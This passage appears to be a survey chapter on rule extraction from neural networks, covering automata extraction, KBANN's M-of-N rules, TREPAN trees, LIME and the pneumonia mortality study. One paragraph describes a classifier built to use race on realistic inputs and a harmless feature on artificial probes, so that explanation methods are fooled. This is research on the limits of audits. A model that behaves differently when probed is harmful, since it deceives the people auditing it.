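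This approach is meant to match the network rather than the language, so it can reveal the network's errors. Weiss and her colleagues found strings that networks misclassified despite perfect scores on their test data. In the drifting parity network, the seven 0s would be such a string. But a search that finds no disagreement doesn't prove that none exists, because the rough division may be wrong about untried strings.

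Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, built automata by merging states rather than by dividing the space of hidden states into a grid of boxes. Their method begins with a separate state for each prefix of the strings in the data, then combines states that appear equivalent. They recovered faithful automata from networks trained on all seven of Tomita's languages. Extraction worked better with more data and, more surprisingly, when training continued after the network had learned its language perfectly. They found that the extra training compressed the hidden states, as one would expect if the network was moving towards the tidy arrangement in Casey's theorem.

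In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Wang, Zhang and colleagues, including Giles, extracted stable rules from networks trained on Tomita's languages. In some cases the rules did better than the networks, a pattern Giles had noticed earlier.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process all the symbols of an input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Extraction methods that need only a model's answers can be applied to transformers with little change, but methods that divide up the hidden state are harder to transfer, because a transformer doesn't have to pass a single state from each symbol to the next. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see a resemblance to automaton extraction in recent work on circuits, the parts of a language model that together carry out a particular task.

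A transformer could compute parity by combining neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. The string 10110010 becomes 1001, then 11, then 0, so three rounds are enough to find that the number of 1s is even. The two-state automaton gives the same answer for every string, but takes eight steps on this one, and its running parity after the third or fifth symbol need not appear anywhere in the transformer.

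Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas found in 2025 that transformers can learn to work in roughly this way. They trained language models to follow a sequence of swaps among several objects, a task that an automaton handles one swap at a time. The models learned one of two methods, both of which combined groups of swaps across layers. An automaton could predict where the objects would end up, but its states would not match the model's intermediate steps.

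## M-of-N rules: reading rules off the weights

An automaton shows how a recurrent network's state changes, but leaves out the weights that cause the changes. Other researchers tried to turn the weights into if-then rules, mostly in networks that process each input independently. They wanted an expert system that could learn from past cases and still explain its answers. Scott, Clancey and colleagues had argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and other users are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

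### Explanations without stored rules

In the mid-1980s Stephen Gallant, at Northeastern University, built a system called MACIE whose knowledge base is a table of whole-number weights. A learning program sets the weights from examples. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (1987), Gallant found it amusing that MACIE justifies its conclusions with if-then rules, although its knowledge base contains none.

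One of his examples shows where such rules can come from. The system has to choose among three conclusions using three inputs, each worth +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 if unknown. The conclusion with the highest score wins. So far, the system knows only that V2 is true:

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
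| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7 points, and the two unknown inputs can change that gap by at most 2, so the system rules out G2. G3 leads G1 by only 3, and V3 alone can change that gap by 9, so the system asks the user about V3. If V3 is true, G1 wins whatever the value of V1. Nobody wrote the rule "if V3 is true, conclude G1", but it follows from the weights for every combination of the other inputs.

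Gallant's main example is an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons, using a fuel cell to produce the water and electricity. The network has eight unreliable readings and nine possible diagnoses. Gallant points out that the network diagnoses a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges look normal, if the other readings fit one. This has some justification, because the gauges are wrong 15% and 25% of the time, and he had told the system to treat hydrogen faults as especially important. But a broken fuel cell produces the same pattern in the other readings. With Gallant's own figures for frequency, importance and noise, the hydrogen fault scores 20 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.75 here and the fuel cell scores 2 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 1.28, so the fuel cell is the better diagnosis. The network's mistake is easy to check once someone states it as a rule, but would be hard to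 spot in a table of weights.

### Searching for sufficient inputs

To describe a unit completely, a reader needs every set of inputs that is enough to turn it on. Consider a unit with six on-off inputs, whose weights are 6.2, 6.1, 6.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. It turns on if its total exceeds a threshold of 10.9, which is the same as having a bias of −10.9. (This is a slightly simplified version of an example from Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*.)

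A subset search tries single inputs first, then pairs, then larger sets. No single input is enough here, but three pairs are. Inputs 1 and 2 give 12.3, inputs 1 and 3 give 12.2, and inputs 2 and 3 give 12.1. Every larger set that works contains one of these pairs, so the search ends with three rules.

Search time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Six inputs have 64 subsets, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. Saito and Nakano, who used a similar method for medical diagnosis in 1988, limited each rule to four conditions. They still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

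Such a limit also assumes that the network has no important rules with more conditions. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that for one of their tasks, even the lowest safe limit could require checking more than 100,000 sets. They also noticed that the long lists of rules from such searches often hid a simple pattern. If a unit has ten inputs with equal weights and any five are enough to turn it on, a subset search produces 252 rules that could be replaced by the single rule "at least 5 of these 10".

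This is an M-of-N rule, the same form as the shorter description of Craven's five-input unit, which required at least two of three conditions. Ordinary rules are special cases, since "3 of 3" means "and" and "1 of 3" means "or".

### From rough rules to a network

Towell and Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, extracted rules from networks they had built from experts' rules, rather than from arbitrary networks. The experts' rules can be incomplete and partly wrong. The system, KBANN, turns them into a network, trains the network by backpropagation, and then extracts a corrected set of rules.

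Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, explain the first stage in detail. Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each of its conditions becomes a connection with a large weight. The rule "A if B, C and D" could have weights of 4 and a threshold of 10, because three true conditions total 12 and two total only 8.

A second rule, such as "A if D, E, F and G", can't feed the same unit, because B, C and E together would add up to 12 and turn the unit on even though neither rule applies. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own hidden unit and turns A on when either hidden unit is on.

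The program then adds connections with weights close to zero, so that training can use information the experts left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. KBANN's hidden units also start with names, such as "minus 10 region", whereas Hinton had to work out after training what his family-tree units stood for.

### The procedure step by step

After training, the M-of-N procedure processes each hidden and output unit in six steps. For the unit with six inputs, they go as follows:

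1. Group similar weights. The procedure repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This gives one group of 6.2, 6.1 and 6.0, and another of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, here 6.1 or 1.1.
3. Drop any group that can't change the outcome. The small weights add up to 3.3. With one large input on, the most the unit can reach is 6.1 + 3.3 = 9.4, which is below the threshold. With two large inputs on, it is already at 12.2. The small weights therefore never matter.
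4. Freeze the remaining weights and retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have changed when a unit comes on. This unit doesn't need it.
5. Write the unit as a rule: it is on if 6.1 × (the number of inputs 1, 2 and 3 that are on) exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify. Since 10.9/6.1 is about 1.8, the rule becomes "at least 2 of inputs 1, 2 and 3".

The time this takes grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections to each unit, so doubling the connections multiplies the time by about eight. In a subset search, adding one connection can double the time.

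Some units don't simplify so well. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that turns on if 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. This becomes three rules: the unit turns on if at least two conditions in the first group are true, if at least one in the first and two in the second are true, or if all three in the second are true. If a unit would need more than five such rules, the procedure leaves it as a weighted sum.

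Step 3 can also introduce errors. Suppose the threshold in the worked example were 9 instead of 10.9. The small weights would then matter in three of the 64 possible cases, those where exactly one large input and all three small ones are on. When arithmetic alone can't show that a group is irrelevant, the procedure goes through the training examples and drops the group if removing it never changes whether the unit is on. If none of the three cases appears in the training data, the procedure still produces "at least 2 of inputs 1, 2 and 3", which is wrong for those cases, and checking the rule against the training data won't reveal the error.

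### Promoters and splice junctions

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology, recognizing promoters and recognizing splice junctions in DNA. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where an enzyme binds to begin reading a gene. A splice junction is a boundary between DNA that a cell uses to make a protein and DNA that it cuts out first. They took starting rules for both tasks from the biological literature, but these rules were poor. The promoter rules rejected all 106 examples, so they were right only about the half that weren't promoters.

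| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 106 | 1,000, chosen from 3,190 |
| Letters of DNA in each example | 57 | 60 |
| Accuracy of the starting rules | 50% | 61% |
| Rules from the subset search | 322 | 364 |
| Subset rules' agreement with the network | 87% | 86% |
| M-of-N rules' agreement with the network | 99% | 93% |

The agreement figures are for training examples. To measure accuracy on new examples, Towell and Shavlik ran tenfold cross-validation ten times. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from and significantly more accurate than the subset rules. They were also significantly more accurate than the rules from three programs that don't use networks: C4.5; LINUS, which gives C4.5 the experts' conclusions as extra inputs; and EITHER, which edits the experts' rules directly. On splice junctions, C4.5 and LINUS did as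 well as the M-of-N rules and the networks, and only the subset rules were clearly worse. EITHER couldn't handle that task because the starting rules used "not".

The promoter result needs some caution. Vidal, in *KBANN Results*, reports 4 errors in 106 sequences for KBANN networks and 8 for ordinary backpropagation, a difference of four sequences. The negative examples were also less varied than their number suggests. Towell and Shavlik cut all 53, each 57 letters long, from one stretch of about 1,500 letters of virus DNA. Fifty-three pieces without overlap would need 3,021 letters, so many of them must overlap, and some test examples probably shared long runs of letters with training examples.

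The M-of-N rules were much easier to read than the networks or the hundreds of subset rules, though the programs that don't use networks produced slightly smaller rule sets. For a network trained on all the promoter examples, they fit in a list of nine, where the network had about 3,000 connections. Towell and Shavlik still called them "somewhat murky", and one of them shows why. One of the experts' rules had required the letters T, A and T at 12, 11 and 7 places before the start of the gene. An extracted rule covers the same three places. It requires at least two of the following:

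- C at place 12
- A at place 11
- T at place 7

It also requires that none of these be true:

- A or G at place 12
- C, G or T at place 11
- C or G at place 7

Only three of the 64 possible combinations, TAT, CAT and CAA, satisfy the corrected rule. The rule keeps the experts' pattern and adds two variants, but few readers would see that at first glance.

The rules also provided some evidence about biology. The experts had included conditions on the twist of the DNA helix, and the network learned to ignore them. EITHER dropped them too, and LINUS seldom used them. The three programs learn in different ways, so a quirk in one of them is unlikely to explain the agreement, though it could still come from the 106 sequences they all used.

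### Rules that correct their network

The rules agreed with the networks much less often when the networks were wrong. On the training examples that a network got wrong, the M-of-N rules gave the network's answer 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. A promoter example has only two possible answers, so the rules were right on the other 90%. The rules are therefore more useful for finding promoters than for predicting when the network will fail.

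In some early tests, the extracted rules did better on new examples than the networks they came from, which surprised Towell (1991, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*). Omlin and Giles saw the same with their extracted automata. Towell and Shavlik concluded that extraction removes many small weights that fit accidents of the training data. When they changed the training to reduce this overfitting, the promoter networks improved while the rules stayed about the same, so the rules lost their advantage.

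Towell and Shavlik also tried the method on artificial problems with known correct rules. In one, an imaginary robot belongs to a class if exactly two of six statements about it are true. This takes 15 ordinary rules with six conditions each, but a single M-of-N rule can express it as "at least 2 of the 6, and not at least 3". They damaged the correct rules, built networks from the damaged versions, and enlarged the training set until the network and the extracted rules classified all 432 robots correctly. Whenever the method learned this concept, it recovered the correct rule, usually from fewer examples than the network needed to classify every robot. But for seven of the 15 kinds of damage, the network couldn't learn even its training examples, and then the extracted rules were rarely right either. A standard network with random starting weights could learn the task from 47% of the robots,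 so starting with incorrect rules can be worse than starting with none.

### What the method needs

The method assumes every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off. In the worked example, if the inputs come from hidden units whose activation is 0.9 when they are on, inputs 1 and 2 give 0.9 × 12.3 = 11.07, still above the threshold of 10.9. Inputs 2 and 3 give 0.9 × 12.1 = 10.89, just below it. The rule "at least 2 of 3" is then wrong for inputs 2 and 3, though the weights haven't changed. Researchers can make the assumption more accurate by using a steeper logistic curve, but that also changes the network.

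Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* uses ranges of activation instead. If inputs 1 and 2 are both between 0.9 and 1 and the others are anywhere from 0 to 1, the total is at least 11.07, so it always exceeds the unit's threshold. For inputs 2 and 3, the minimum is 10.89, which is too low to support the corresponding rule.

The method also requires the weights to form groups, which they don't in many trained networks. In the symmetry network from 1986, hidden unit A has weights of 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. No two are within 0.25 of each other, so step 1 puts each weight in its own group, and the final rule is just the original list of weights. That unit has a simple explanation, but it depends on the weights having different sizes, which an M-of-N rule cannot express.

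The third requirement is that the hidden units' names still fit after training. An extracted rule uses the labels that the experts' rules gave to these units, so it is misleading if training has changed what a unit responds to. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in their networks, but they cited work by Richard Sutton suggesting that this may not be true in general. They thought the risk was greatest when the experts' vocabulary lacked a concept that the task required. Backpropagation would then adapt an existing unit to represent the missing concept, and an extracted rule could predict the network's answers perfectly while still using the unit's old label.

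Researchers can instead add new hidden units for missing concepts, but these units have no names. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, did this for splice junctions. They connected each extra unit to only 20 neighbouring letters of DNA and to one output, and named it after the region it covered. Some units activated when a pattern was absent and had a negative weight to the output, which produced rules full of double negatives, so the researchers reversed the signs. They also had to make the logistic curve steeper for some of the new units, whose activations didn't settle near 0 or 1 by themselves.

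The rules for these units were short, and one consisted only of the letters C, A and G just before the junction. The rules were also fairly consistent across the ten runs of a cross-validation test. In a typical set, 14 of the 20 conditions appeared in at least six of the other nine runs. But any two runs shared 89% of their training examples, so this is weak evidence that new data would produce similar rules.

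### Opening the network or only questioning it

By the mid-1990s, researchers had developed enough extraction methods to need a classification. Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* describes how researchers had moved from studying internal representations in particular domains to seeking more general forms of knowledge, such as the rules of an expert system. The 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues sorts the methods mainly by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods examine that structure, like the methods Craven called local, while pedagogical methods only query the network for outputs, like those Craven called global. Eclectic methods, the third category, combine the two approaches.

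The subset search and the M-of-N procedure are both decompositional. They can reveal intermediate steps, such as a promoter needing both a "minus 10" and a "minus 35" region, but each works only if the network meets the method's assumptions. A pedagogical method avoids those assumptions but describes only the network's behaviour. Because it doesn't examine individual units, it can't mislabel a KBANN unit that no longer matches its label, but it also can't detect the mismatch.

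In *Truth will come to light* (1998), Tickle, Andrews and colleagues observed that most rule-extraction techniques were still designed for feedforward networks, which have no loops. They also revisited the 1995 classification and discussed where the field should go next.

### Training networks to have readable weights

One solution for a method that needs grouped weights is to group them during training. Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with soft weight-sharing, which Steven Nowlan and Hinton had designed to help networks generalize. A penalty pulls each weight towards the centre of one of several groups, and the centres move as well. Weights of 5.7 and 6.4, which are too far apart for step 1 to merge, might both end up close to 6.

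Soft weight-sharing let Craven and Shavlik use the M-of-N procedure on networks that hadn't started from experts' rules. The extracted rules generalized better than those from C4.5 and were, in their judgement, "reasonably comprehensible". Soft weight-sharing doesn't label the hidden units, though, so a reader still has to work out what each one stands for.

Recent work on language models applies a similar idea, but pushes most weights to zero instead of into groups. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code this way, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed the parts of the model the task didn't need and examined the rest.

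One task was to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. In the part of the model that did this, one unit detected quotation marks of either kind and another distinguished single marks from double ones. A later step copied the type of the opening mark to where the quotation had to end. This small part could do the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed only this part. Towell and Shavlik had checked their rules mainly by comparing answers, which is a weaker test of whether rules describe how a network works.

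KBANN's procedure discards small weights after training, so the rules can disagree with the network. In a weight-sparse model, most of the discarding happens during training, so the model that people read is much closer to the one that runs. However, Gao and colleagues found that making weights sparser reduced a model's capability. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than leading language models have. They also had no experts' rules to supply names, so they inferred each unit's role from when it was active and what it was connected to, much as Hinton had done with 24 people and six units.

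## TREPAN: a decision tree fitted to a network's answers

The M-of-N procedure works only if a network's weights fall into groups and its units are almost always fully on or fully off. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN, a method that needs neither condition because it never looks at the weights. It uses the network as an oracle, meaning a source that gives an answer for any input, and fits a decision tree to those answers. A decision tree is a flow chart in which each internal node applies a test to the input and each leaf gives an answer. The name stands for "trees parroting networks", though Craven says the real inspiration was the word's metaphorical sense. (Trepanning is the old practice of drilling a hole in the skull.)

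Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* had already treated extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through possible rules. That method produced rules and checked whether the network gave the same answer for every input in a region, which is hard to establish for a network with hidden units. TREPAN queries the model on one complete input at a time, so it works on almost any trained model. Its tree also gives an answer for every input, whereas when rules are collected one by one, it gets harder and harder to tell which inputs they don't yet cover.

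### Growing the tree

TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, mistakes included. It starts with a tree that is a single leaf, then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the leaf where expansion could raise fidelity most. Its score is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that receives 60% of inputs and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.03. One that receives 10% and matches on 60% scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first.
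2. Generate extra inputs that would arrive at this leaf, until there are at least 1,000 including the real examples.
3. Ask the network for its answer to each new input.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by adding others. "A and B", for example, can grow into "at least 2 of A, B and C" or "all of A, B and C".
5. Make this the leaf's test and add a new leaf for each outcome.

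TREPAN does not split a leaf if, with 95% confidence, the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. Under Craven's formula, 52 identical answers are enough to meet this condition. The tree stops growing at 15 tests unless the user sets a different limit.

TREPAN models how often each feature takes each value in the training data, then generates inputs by drawing each feature separately. Tests higher in the tree restrict these draws. In Craven's example, x₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and x₂ is true half the time. To reach one leaf, an input must have x₁ above 0.4 and meet at least one of two conditions, x₁ below 0.6 or x₂ true. TREPAN chooses one of the two conditions to enforce, with odds of 2 to 3, and draws the remaining values at random.

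This procedure doesn't quite reproduce the distribution of inputs at the leaf, although Craven writes that it does. Under the model, both conditions hold for 25% of the inputs that reach the leaf, but they hold for 40% of the inputs that TREPAN generates. The mismatch may slightly distort the choice of tests, but it doesn't affect the published fidelity figures, which come from real test cases.

### Why the extra inputs help

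An ordinary tree-learning program such as C4.5 divides its training examples at every test, so it chooses the lowest tests from very few examples. Suppose a node in a tree for recognising promoters holds eight real examples, and the network calls four of them promoters. Each example has 57 letters of DNA. Even if all the letters were random, there would be about a 43% chance that some letter at some position, such as an A at position 12, separated the two groups perfectly. With 1,000 examples, the chance would be practically zero.

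Craven tested this by running TREPAN without the extra inputs on six tasks. Fidelity was clearly worse on three and hardly changed on two others, one of which already had 15,000 training examples.

On the sixth task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the extra inputs lowered fidelity from over 95% to 89.3%. Craven attributes this to the fact that many of the features in these data depend on one another, which TREPAN ignores when it draws each feature separately. A program that drew sex and pregnancy separately, for example, would generate pregnant men, and the tree would then use up tests on cases that never occur. Drawing every value with equal probability, regardless of the training data, was even worse on this task.

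### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agree, on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes.

| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
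| Examples | 303 | 468 | 20,000 | 435 |
| Network's accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| C4.5's accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| TREPAN's accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| TREPAN's fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Fidelity where the network is wrong | 90% | 40% | 58% | 83% |
| Tests in C4.5's tree | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Tests in TREPAN's tree | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
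| Conditions in TREPAN's tests | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters task. They also beat the trees from ID2-of-3, which learns trees with M-of-N tests directly from the data, so the form of the tests can't explain the whole advantage. Fitting trees to the network's answers seems to have worked better than fitting them to the raw data.

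Craven and Shavlik do not give the figures for cases where the network is wrong, but these can be calculated from the other rows. Each task has two possible answers, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On promoters they disagree in 14.3% of cases, and the network is right 3 percentage points more often than the tree. The tree must therefore be right, and the network wrong, in 5.65% of cases. The network is wrong in 9.4% of cases, so the tree repeats the network's mistake in the remaining 3.75%, or 40% of the network's mistakes. The tree is therefore a poor guide to when the network fails, as are the M-of-N rules for promoters.

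Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls the conflict between the two measures the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. He resolves it by separating two goals. Fidelity doesn't matter to people who use a network only to get a good set of rules, while accuracy doesn't matter to those who want to understand the network.

Craven and Shavlik argue from the sizes in the table that TREPAN's trees are as comprehensible as ordinary decision trees. This is reasonable for three of the tasks, but TREPAN's promoter trees have about twice as many conditions as C4.5's. In Craven's thesis, which allowed up to 31 tests, they averaged 105.5 conditions, compared with 7 for C4.5. Craven suggests that the promoter networks gave weight to many of the 57 positions, which a small tree can't express.

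### Networks that other people had trained

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had built without intending to extract anything from them. Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained one to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. TREPAN's tree for predicting whether the rate would rise or fall had only five tests. It agreed with the network on about 80% of days and was right on 60.6% of the 216 test days, compared with 61.6% for the network and 52.8% for C4.5. With so few days, none of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant at the 5% level.

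Although the tree's fidelity was only 80%, trading on its predictions would have earned nearly as much as trading on the network's. Most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so a tiny difference could turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The tree did much better on the large movements, which mattered most for profit.

Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained the other network to control four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. For each lift, it estimated the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, then took the better option. TREPAN's tree described this policy with four tests and matched the network's choice about 90% of the time. Craven plotted the two estimates for a sample of the disagreements and found that they were nearly equal in most cases, so the tree's choice was usually almost as good by the network's estimates.

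### What a fidelity of 95% can hide

The disagreements between the tree and the network may include the cases that matter most. Suppose a network recommends either a full or a reduced dose of a drug, and a tree agrees with it on 9,500 of 10,000 patients. One of the tree's leaves assigns a reduced dose to everyone over 75. Of the 2,000 patients over 75, 40 have kidney failure, and the network recommends a full dose for all 40, which could kill them.

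| Patients | Number | Tree and network agree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 with kidney failure | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 9,960 | 9,500 | 95.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

A doctor who read the tree would conclude that the network protects these patients. TREPAN might not correct the error, because a test that picked them out would raise fidelity only from 95% to 95.4%. The tree is limited to 15 tests, and TREPAN may use them all on more common disagreements between the tree and the network. The rule for closing a leaf can also miss rare cases. If 1% of the inputs at a node are exceptions, a random sample of 52 inputs will contain none of them 59% of the time. A larger sample helps, but a test set of 300 patients, about the size of the heart-disease data, would still contain nobody from the dangerous group 30% of the time.

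A researcher who suspected a problem could easily check by running the network on 1,000 invented patients with kidney failure. But the researcher would first have to think of kidney failure, and nothing in the tree points to it.

The 95% fidelity also depends on who the patients are. In a clinic where half of them were over 75 and had kidney failure, the same tree's fidelity to the network would be about 48%. A change of inputs doesn't always lower fidelity. Craven built the lift tree from a simulation in which people only travelled down, where its fidelity was 89.4%. It was 90.8% when passengers travelled both ways, and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic.

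Even a tree that matched all of the network's answers would not show how the network computes them. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks (2020)* says that such methods may be adequate for transparency, although they assign no meaning to hidden variables.

Queries can at least show which inputs a network depends on. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading in the training data, and the network uses only one of them. A tree fitted only to real examples might test either sensor and still have perfect fidelity. If TREPAN generates inputs in which the readings differ, the network's outputs will show which sensor it uses. Unrealistic inputs like these lowered fidelity in the telephone task, so a researcher may have to choose between a tree that fits ordinary cases and one that tests the inputs the network uses.

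### Why rule extraction had little impact

Craven thought that earlier extraction methods had two main weaknesses. Many worked only on networks with a particular design or training procedure, and many couldn't handle large networks or produced far too many rules for them. TREPAN addressed both. It could describe a combination of 20 networks with more than 10,000 weights and biases as easily as a single small network. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997), Craven and Shavlik made the practical case for extraction to people looking for patterns in large collections of data. A network may suit a problem better than a tree-learning program, and extraction lets them use the network and still get a description they can read.

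Two years later, however, Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction* that the field had not had the impact it should have had after nearly a decade of active research. They blamed a research agenda that had overlooked several issues. They did not blame a lack of demand, because they thought the need for comprehensible descriptions of complex models was greater than ever.

Network size remained an obstacle long afterwards. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks (2023)* found that most of the methods it reviewed were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. TREPAN has no such limit, but a tree of 15 tests can describe a large network well only if the network's behaviour is simple.

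### Surrogates for a single answer

A simple model that stands in for a complicated one is now usually called a surrogate. TREPAN's tree is a global surrogate because it covers all inputs. *The truth is in there* (Tickle, Golea and colleagues, 1997) had distinguished between explaining one of a network's decisions and explaining everything the network has learned. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin took up the narrower task with LIME, which became one of the best-known surrogate methods. To explain one answer, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula can be short because it only has to match the model near the original input.

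Like TREPAN, LIME also relies on artificial inputs, and in 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how to exploit this. They built a classifier that based its decisions on race when the input looked like a real person's record, and on a harmless feature when it looked artificial. Most of LIME's altered copies looked artificial, so its explanations often pointed to the harmless feature. LIME's surrogate could closely match the classifier's answers on the altered copies and still misrepresent how the classifier treated real people.

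Measuring fidelity on real cases, as Craven and Shavlik did with their test sets, would expose a trick like this one. Some later methods also estimate fidelity for each leaf, with a range of uncertainty, so a user can see where the tree matches the network poorly. In the dosing example, though, the leaf for patients over 75 could still have a fidelity of 95%, because the 40 patients with kidney failure make up only 2% of that leaf's cases.

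### Proving that a rule always holds

The alternative to sampling is to prove that a rule holds for every input it covers. If the network's internals can't be inspected, this can require testing every one of those inputs. A network that takes 57 letters of DNA as input could give an unexpected answer for just one of about 2 × 10³⁴ possible sequences, and only testing them all is certain to find it.

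Looking inside the network helps, but the problem remains hard in general. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) was an early study of this difficulty. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) gives exact results for networks without loops. It defines a rule as a statement of the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ", which a single exception makes false. The main theorem concerns networks of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the weights are rational numbers and the network computes exactly, deciding whether a given set of rules holds is co-NP-complete, both for M-of-N rules and for simpler rules that only compare single inputs and outputs with fixed limits.

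Co-NP-complete means that a false rule always has a short disproof, but that a polynomial-time method for settling every case would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. For example, a puzzle might require "a or b", "not a, or b" and "not b". One unit for each requirement outputs 1 if a and b satisfy it and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds these values, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, so it reaches 1 only if all three requirements hold at once. No choice of a and b satisfies all three, so the rule "the output is always below 1" is true. Checking that rule is the same task as showing that the puzzle has no solution, which can be extremely hard for puzzles with many variables.

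The same construction shows why finding the shortest correct set of rules is hard. If a puzzle has no solution, the output never reaches 1, so no rules are needed to describe when it does. A program that always found the shortest set would therefore also determine whether any given puzzle has a solution.

Explaining a single answer can be hard too. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers (2021)* studies how to find the smallest set of "on" features in a positively classified input that would still produce a positive answer if every other feature were off. This problem is NP-hard for networks of on-off units. The paper also proves hardness results for decision lists, which are if-then rules in a fixed order, so a readable format doesn't guarantee that every question about a model is easy to answer.

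TREPAN avoids these problems by accepting an approximate tree. The time it needs to expand a node grows at most with the square of the number of examples and the cube of the number of features. Craven also barred any feature from appearing in two M-of-N tests on the same path, because otherwise generating an input that reaches a leaf could require solving a hard logic problem.

Wurm's theorems describe the worst case, and they don't cover the logistic units that most networks of the 1990s used. A complete check may be practical for a small ReLU network. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and a computer can quickly look for an exception. A network with 20 hidden units has at most about a million on-off patterns to check, but one with 100 could have about 10³⁰.

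Thrun verified some extracted rules in the 1990s using ranges of activation, which Wurm overlooks when he says that, as far as he knows, nobody had tried to verify such rules before. Wurm also asks whether the rules in a set can contradict one another and whether they determine an answer for every input, and shows that these questions can be as hard as verifying the rules. A decision tree needs neither check, because every input ends up at exactly one leaf.

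## The pneumonia study: a readable model reveals a dangerous pattern

The methods described so far examine a network's parts or query it. In the 1990s, researchers on a medical project instead learned something important about a network by reading a different model trained on the same data.

### Eight methods with similar scores

Some people with pneumonia need hospital care, while others can recover safely and more cheaply at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight learning methods for identifying the low-risk patients. Their data covered 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each record had 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and any history of asthma.

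The methods included logistic regression, the standard method in medicine, which adds up weighted findings and passes the total through the logistic function. The others were a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights, a rule learner, a form of decision tree, a search for similar past patients, and three methods related to Bayesian networks.

Cooper and colleagues took the patients each model rated safest and counted how many had died. They varied the size of this group from 10% to 60% of the test patients, and at each size the models' death rates were within one percentage point of each other. With the safest 30%, the death rate was below 1.5% for every model. A one-point gap would matter at rates this low, but no model differed significantly from logistic regression. Only two of the 870 or so patients the network rated safest had died. But Cooper and colleagues estimated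 that confirming differences as small as those they saw between logistic regression and the other models would take at least 27,000 patients, and in some cases more than two million.

The models differed much more in size. The smallest used nine findings and ten numbers, while the rule learner's models averaged 204 rules.

### The asthma rule

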